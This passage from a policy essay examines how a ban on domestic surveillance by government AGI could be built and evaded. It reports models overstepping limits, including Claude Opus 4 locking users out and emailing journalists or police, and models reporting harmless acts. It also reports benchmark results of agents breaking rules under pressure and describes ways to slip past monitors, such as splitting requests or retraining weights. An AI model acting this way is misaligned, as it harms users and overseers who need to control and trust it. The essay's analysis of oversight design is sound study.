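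It also tells Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on whether the law requires them. Claude might therefore refuse to compile a list of protesters even if doing so were legal. That would fill the largest gap in law-following AI, but the Pentagon rejected this kind of limit in Anthropic's contract, and the General Services Administration's draft clause would forbid it.

The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a principle that the company's models should never be used for persecution or mass surveillance. It also tells the models not to act illegally or produce political content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. It doesn't define mass surveillance, so an agency could argue that a list of people at three protests is too small to qualify.

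The two documents differ in scope. OpenAI presents its principle as covering all deployments. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Either company can revise its document, and a protester tracked by an agency could not sue under it. To bind government versions to a specification, Congress would have to require one by law and have someone test the version that agencies actually use.

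### One request, five safeguards

Suppose an official asks a government AGI to name everyone who attended three protests against the president. The official's agency has bought phone location data and holds street-camera footage. Forethought proposes several safeguards that could work alongside the model's training, and they would handle the request as follows.

| Safeguard | What it sees | What it decides | What it records |
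|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following model | The request and any reason given | Whether to answer, refuse or ask for a legal basis | Its answer and reasons |
| Approval by several officials | The request, reason and likely number of names | Whether the search may run | Who approved it and why |
| Automatic alert | Signs that a request targets political activity | Whether to notify a court or committee | A notice held outside the agency |
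| Complete log | Every request, including refused ones | Nothing | The user, data, answer and model version |
| Model fingerprint | The model's file, not the request | Whether the file matches the tested version | A match or a mismatch |

When an official asks for the names of people at protests, the model should first ask why. If someone started a fire at each protest and a judge has issued a warrant, a list of the people present may be legitimate evidence. If the official gives no reason, the model can stop without settling any constitutional question, much as Colonel Kim did when the helicopters' purpose was unclear.

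Approval by several people adds little if they all answer to the boss who wants the list, so at least one should come from outside the agency. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests that bigger decisions should need more approvers and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. A domestic-use ban could likewise require more approvals for searches that name more people.

The alert would go to a body like the FISA Court or a congressional committee. It could arrive within minutes, far sooner than the reports overseers now receive. That body could then use the log to check the context. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and create records as they work. This holds only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

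Engineers can fingerprint a model by running a calculation on its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to produce a short code. Changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different code. If several bodies keep copies of the original code, they can check whether anyone has altered the model since its tests. The fingerprint doesn't show whether the original model was any good, and it doesn't cover the instructions an agency gives the model or the software around it, which would need separate checks.

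The official could spread the work over several weeks, in parts that each look like routine crowd planning. The model may not flag any one of them, and the officials who approve them may not notice anything wrong either. The filters that OpenAI kept under its Pentagon contract would have the same problem. An alert that checks requests one at a time would not go off, and the fingerprint would still match.

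Only the log contains the whole pattern of requests. A reviewer who checked it against each user's duties, as Forethought suggests, might ask why someone in the parks service needs to identify phones. The review would work better if the reviewer counted how many people an official had identified, whatever the stated purpose of each request. But the reviewer would still miss any step the official took on another system, and would probably notice the pattern only after the official had most of the names.

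### Whether models refuse

In experiments, language models often obeyed instructions they should have refused. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks where cheating paid and people gave instructions to either human agents or language models. When told to cheat fully, the models were far more likely than the humans to comply. Ethical warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

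*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., December 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios. Each scenario had one version in which the instructions demanded misconduct and another in which only pressure to meet a performance target encouraged it. The rate at which models broke ethical, legal or safety rules ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 percent, with nine of the 12 between 30 and 50 percent. Some models recognised in a separate test that their actions were wrong, so knowing the rules was not enough to make them obey.

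Newer models may do better, and neither experiment involved a government official asking about protesters. The wide range of results still matters for procurement. If one model breaks the rules 50 times as often as another, a legal duty to use "law-following AI" means little without a required test score. The test would need to include requests with a plausible official reason, because those are the ones an agency would make.

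### Whoever holds the model can change it

An agency that has the model's weights can retrain it to be more obedient. Forethought acknowledges that any further training could produce a model that acts against its original specification, and that technical staff do such training often. It wants more research, and suggests dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code.

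Those measures depend on the organisation wanting to keep its safeguards. If a president ordered the retraining, the fingerprint would change, but the agency could say that it had updated the model. The check is useful only if somebody outside the agency must approve each new version before anyone uses it. O'Keefe and his co-authors raise the possibility of chips that would run only certified AI agents, and Congress could require the government to use such chips. The hardware would then enforce the restriction, though the government might still control the office that issues the certificates.

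Built-in limits are weakest against a determined president, who could have the system retrained, and more useful against an official who has access to it but no authority to retrain it. They would also make a president's plan more visible, since retraining requires engineers, who can refuse or talk to a reporter. That protection would shrink if AI systems did the retraining.

### When government lawyers call an order lawful

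Suppose the official attaches a secret Justice Department opinion concluding that the protest list is legal. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress could require a government AI to disregard such an interpretation. If the system always accepted these opinions, it would comply when given one like John Yoo's for the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme, but if it never accepted them, it would be overruling the lawyers of an elected president.

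Forethought describes three ways for an AI system to settle unclear cases, but none fully solves this problem. The system could follow the intent of the people who wrote the ban, but that intent may be hidden from everyone else. It could judge for itself, but it may then accept a loophole. It could also defer to a court or committee, but this is more dangerous with AI than with people, because an AI system might keep obeying a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, when people would stop.

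Forethought thinks it more promising to have the system predict what a committee would decide if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined. This method would at least stop a corrupt committee from commanding the system directly. But the developers would have to decide what good faith means, which would give them some of the power the method was meant to take from the authors.

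Courts pose a related risk, because if every government AI system followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change how all of them behaved overnight. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. In the case of the protest list, the system could pause when it receives a new secret opinion and send the question to that panel. A few days' delay would do little harm there, but it could be dangerous if the request concerned an attack planned for the same evening. The ban would therefore need an emergency procedure with a prompt review afterwards.

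### Refusing too much and reporting too much

A system that refuses every doubtful request would obstruct legitimate work. Its refusal might delay police in finding a kidnapped child because the suspect had attended a political rally, and a leader who wanted to remove the safeguards could cite the case.

Participants at the 2025 workshop also noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules (O'Keefe and colleagues). They worried that a model might learn from crime statistics to refuse a request from a man that it would grant to a woman. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a system should not obey every law perfectly. For a domestic-use ban, it seems best to have the system strictly refuse a few acts, such as listing people by their politics, and to let it ask questions about the rest.

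Governments could avoid these problems by not using AI agents for sensitive work. O'Keefe and his co-authors are sceptical of this, because foreign rivals may use them anyway and the government may need trusted AI to supervise the systems that private companies build. They take no firm position on when a prohibition would be right. It could still make sense for narrow tasks that nobody needs done, such as ranking citizens by their opinions.

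Alerts also carry risks, particularly if the model chooses whom to tell. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of their systems or emailed journalists and the police when testers had told it to take initiative and shown it serious wrongdoing. Later that year, Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, an auditing tool, and found that some tried to report a company for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy. A model that made the same mistake in an intelligence agency could expose an informant.

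Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough. An alert to a court or committee named in law is safer, because staff with security clearances would read it before anyone acted. The alert could still reveal in detail what the executive is investigating, including any investigation of the recipients themselves. A legislator suspected of taking foreign money, for instance, should not learn about the investigation from such an alert.

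## Why limits were evaded, and where they held

Officials who want to use an AGI in ways that a domestic-use ban forbids will probably try methods that have worked before. Five methods recur in the American cases, and the largest evasions combined several.

The easiest way to evade a limit was to keep the rule and change what a word in it meant, which the government could do without a vote in Congress. It interpreted "relevant" to cover nearly every phone record in the country, and the Defense Department did not count messages as "collected" until someone had processed them.

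Officials also evaded limits by giving the work to someone the limits did not bind. Data brokers sell phone locations that police would need a warrant to demand, and a governor's National Guard can do police work that the Army cannot. An allied intelligence service can help in the same way. In February 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency, had broken human rights law by receiving NSA data on people in Britain under secret rules. By then the government had disclosed a summary of the rules, which made the sharing lawful, and the sharing continued.

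Exceptions to the limits also grew. The CIA used its search for foreign influence to justify keeping files on antiwar Americans. The Privacy Act exempts "authorized" law enforcement, and each attorney general could widen what was authorized. Stellar Wind relied on a secret legal opinion that the NSA's own lawyers were not allowed to read. When officials broke the law, as the CIA did by opening mail, prosecutors usually did not charge them.

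A judge who interpreted the rule independently could have stopped many of these evasions, but most never reached an ordinary court while they were going on.

### Who can sue

Federal courts decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff must first show "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. People under secret surveillance can rarely show this because they don't know they are being watched.

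The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the case about the Army's files on civilians. The plaintiffs argued that the files discouraged people from speaking and organising. By five votes to four, the Court held that such a "chill" is not grounds to sue without a specific harm, present or threatened. Chief Justice Warren Burger contrasted the case with others in which the government had used power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", for example by refusing to admit someone to the bar. Three years later, a judge in one of the Wounded Knee cases used the same words to define what the Posse Comitatus Act forbids. The Army could therefore watch civilians without violating the Act or giving them grounds to sue.

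The plaintiffs' case had weaknesses. Most of the Army's information came from the news media and other publications, and the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that his clients were not "cowed and chilled", though he said they spoke for millions who were less brave. Burger also feared that courts would end up permanently supervising the executive, which he thought was Congress's job. Justice William Douglas answered in dissent that no law had authorised the surveillance.

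Before joining the Court, William Rehnquist was a senior Justice Department official and testified at Senator Ervin's hearings that people could not bring this kind of suit. He refused to recuse himself and cast a decisive vote in the majority. A tie would have left the lower court's ruling in place and let the case proceed.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the requirement strictly to a challenge to Section 702. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke to likely foreign targets had sued on the day the law passed. Justice Samuel Alito, for another majority of five, required an injury that was "certainly impending". He reasoned that the plaintiffs were only guessing that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in intercepting the communications, and pick up the plaintiffs'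 own messages. The money they had spent on avoiding surveillance did not count either, since they had chosen to spend it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was about as likely as most future events that common sense predicts.

The plaintiffs warned that if they could not sue, nobody could. Alito replied that this was no reason to let them sue, and that others could challenge the law, including defendants whom the government told about surveillance it had used against them. But the Justice Department was not then telling defendants when its evidence derived from Section 702. It began to do so later that year, after the lawyer who had argued the case for the government discovered that defendants were not being told.

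Snowden's leak gave other plaintiffs the proof they needed. The first order he leaked was addressed to a Verizon company whose customers included the American Civil Liberties Union, which could then show that the NSA had its phone records. This allowed an appeals court to rule in 2015 that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the bulk collection.

Plaintiffs do better when the government demands something openly. In April 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a subpoena for the names of a nonprofit's donors injures the nonprofit as soon as an official issues it, because it deters donors (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). If an agency bought the same names, or had an AGI infer them from payment records, there would be no subpoena, and the nonprofit might still lack standing under *Laird*.

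A current lawsuit involving AI tests this. Three unions sued in October 2025 over a programme that they say searches noncitizens' posts for views the administration dislikes and silences noncitizens with the threat of immigration enforcement. The government argued that the unions lacked standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case proceed on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), which represents the unions. Part of the unions' complaint concerns things the government does openly, such as requiring people who reapply for visas to make their profiles public.

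Less visible monitoring is harder to challenge in court. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that in March a judge in Maine refused to issue an emergency order to stop Homeland Security from collecting data on protesters, citing a lack of evidence at that stage. EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration's Secret Tracking of People* (2026) announced a similar suit in July over an alleged secret policy of keeping information on people who observe immigration enforcement.

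### State secrets

A plaintiff with standing may still be unable to prove the case. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash had asked for the accident report, and the Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. When it became public decades later, the report described maintenance failures and contained very little about the secret equipment on board.

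The privilege keeps a spy from finding out about surveillance by suing, but it can also defeat people who already know about it. In 2004 the government accidentally gave lawyers for an Islamic charity in Oregon a classified document that reportedly showed the NSA had intercepted their calls. An appeals court ruled that they could use neither the document nor their memory of it. They won in 2010 with public evidence, but lost on appeal because Congress had not clearly let people sue the government itself for damages under the part of FISA they had relied on.

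In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), a case about an informant in California mosques, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the state secrets privilege is not displaced by the FISA procedure that lets judges examine some surveillance evidence in private. To displace the privilege, a domestic-use ban would need to say so expressly.

### Opinions that bind the executive

Because so few cases reach judgment, the government's own lawyers often make the final decision on what the law allows. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in the Justice Department advises the president and settles legal disputes between agencies. By long custom, the executive branch treats OLC's opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Courts can reject those opinions, but only if someone manages to bring a case.

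An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also protects the officials who rely on it. In 2009 the department said it would not prosecute CIA interrogators who had acted in good faith within the office's advice. It would be unfair to imprison officials for believing the government's lawyers, but protecting them this way means one bad opinion can remove the criminal penalty from a statute. The public may never see that opinion. In 2014 an appeals court let the department withhold one about how the FBI could obtain phone records.

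An executive order of February 2025 made the president's and the attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees". The order is defensible because it would be chaotic for each agency to follow its own reading of the law, but it leaves a dissenting agency lawyer with little to do except resign or complain to Congress.

### Schlanger and Goldsmith

Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran Homeland Security's civil rights office, credits the reforms of the 1970s with correcting real lawlessness. But her *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) argues that they also led agencies to ask only whether they could lawfully do something, not whether they should.

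The law encourages this. FISA requires agencies to limit what they keep about Americans only as far as intelligence needs allow, so any such need outweighs privacy. Compliance work also draws attention away from policy. In Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, Schlanger counts more than a dozen offices that worked on compliance or civil liberties, of which only two considered policy. She adds that court approval makes a programme harder to oppose, because its defenders can treat a legal programme as a wise one.

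In *Infiltrate the NSA*, Schlanger proposes putting officials inside the agencies to argue for liberty on questions the law doesn't address. She admits that colleagues might ignore them or win them over. Such officials can also simply be dismissed, as Homeland Security moved to do in 2025 with nearly all the staff of her old office.

A reply to Schlanger in Just Security, *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, objects that she takes the agencies' respect for law too much at face value. She later partly conceded the point. After a Senate report described how the CIA had evaded the rules against torture, she wrote in *Intelligence Legalism and the Torture* that the agencies' legalism was "partial at best".

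Jack Goldsmith, who ran OLC in 2003 and 2004, is much more positive about what law achieved. *Power and Constraint* (Goldsmith 2012) argues that presidents after 2001 gained great power but also faced thousands of "barely visible" constraints, and that Congress, courts, reporters, government lawyers and activists pushed back harder than in any earlier war. In *Obama*, Goldsmith argues that President Obama kept most of his predecessor's counterterrorism policies because other institutions had already "vetted, altered, and blessed" them. Goldsmith also cites an investigator inside the CIA who found abuses in its interrogation programme long before the public knew.

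Goldsmith quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think that the legally constrained executive is "a historical curiosity" in national security. In *An insufficiently accountable presidency*, Azmy disputes how much the groups Goldsmith praises can do.

Schlanger and Goldsmith both think that legal review made the president's programmes more legitimate, which Goldsmith counts mainly as a benefit and Schlanger partly as a drawback. In the 2004 revolt over Stellar Wind, lawyers forced the president to back down, as Goldsmith's theory predicts. Four months later, the collection of internet metadata resumed with a court's approval, which illustrates the drawback Schlanger sees in that legitimacy.

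Goldsmith's theory fits detention better than surveillance. Prisoners at Guantánamo know they are being held, and their lawyers can ask a court to release them. The people whose phone records the NSA held did not know about it, and the bulk collection was still secret when Goldsmith's book appeared in 2012. The checks he describes did eventually work, since a leak, a court and Congress ended the program by 2015, but by then it had run for over 13 years.

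### The abuses nobody sees

A list of scandals makes these laws look weaker than they are, because a violation can become a scandal, while an official who thinks of an abuse and drops it usually leaves no trace. We know that Helms rejected a plan to infiltrate American peace groups, and that an IRS commissioner locked Nixon's list in a safe, only because investigators later examined the surrounding events.

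The bias also runs the other way, because the most successful violations may still be secret. Nobody can say which error is larger.

Audits help because they count proper uses as well as improper ones. When Justice Department lawyers checked a set of searches that the FBI had not labelled as being for Americans, they found that 0.6 percent were mislabelled, a rate no leak could have shown. Comparing conduct before and after a rule changes also helps. FBI domestic security investigations fell steeply around the time of Levi's guidelines, and so did searches for Americans in Section 702 data around the 2024 reforms. Both declines began before the rules took effect, so publicity and internal caution explain part of them.

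### Where limits held

| Rule | Binds | Forbids | Main gap | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posse Comitatus Act | Five military services | Executing domestic law | Insurrection Act; state-controlled Guard | Courts, if a case arises | Prison, almost never imposed |
| FBI guidelines | The FBI | Monitoring solely protected activity | Assessments without factual suspicion | Justice Department | Internal discipline |
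| Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence agencies | Covert influence on American politics | President can waive it silently | Agency lawyers, inspectors general, Congress | No penalty of its own |
| FISA orders | Federal officials | Wiretaps at home without a court order | Section 702; data already held | FISA Court | A crime, seldom prosecuted |
| Privacy Act clause | Federal agencies | Records of First Amendment activity | Authorised law enforcement | People who sue | Damages or deletion |
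| Hatch Act | Executive employees | Using office to affect elections | President and vice president | Office of Special Counsel | Dismissal, at the president's choice for top officials |
| 1998 tax law | President, vice president, most of the cabinet | Requesting a particular person's audit | Attorney general | Inspector general | Prison |
| OpenAI's contract | Defense Department | "Intentional" domestic surveillance | "Applicable laws" | OpenAI | Possible termination |

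Most of the penalties depend on someone who answers to the president to enforce them. The Privacy Act is the clearest exception. The founder of an antiwar website used it to make the FBI delete a memo about him.

Limits have held best where the government needed something from an outsider who could refuse. By Just Security's count, courts have dismissed 16 federal lawsuits seeking state voter data, and Homeland Security has withdrawn at least seven requests to identify critics of immigration enforcement after technology companies' users or others challenged them. When the government makes a demand openly, people learn what it wants and have an injury to sue over.

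Precise wording also helped limits hold. Once Congress required each request under Section 215 to name a "specific selection term", the NSA could no longer ask for everyone's phone records. Expiry dates gave Congress repeated chances to tighten the law in this way, because supporters of a surveillance power had to bargain to renew it.

### What an AGI would change

A government that already held the data and owned the AGI would not need to ask an outsider for either, which would remove the check that has worked best. It could also evade the rules faster. An agency that reinterprets a word today has to instruct thousands of employees, some of whom may object. With an AGI, it could add a secret legal opinion to the system's instructions and have every copy apply it the same day. The system might finish profiling a city before anyone could show that an injury was "certainly impending", and fewer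 people would be able to leak the proof.

Complete records could make other failures easier to catch. If the logs included refused requests, auditors could count some of the abuses a rule had prevented, though not those that officials never dared to request. Logs could also show when an agency sent data to a contractor or an ally to finish the work.

The logs could also help with standing. Under ordinary wiretap law, a judge normally has the people named in an order notified within 90 days after the tap ends. A ban could require similar notice to anyone the AGI had profiled by name, and let a judge delay it during a genuine investigation. A protest organiser would then know, and be able to prove, that an agency had ranked her. The government would probably claim that the log was a state secret, so the ban would also have to let a judge read it in private and decide the case based on its contents.
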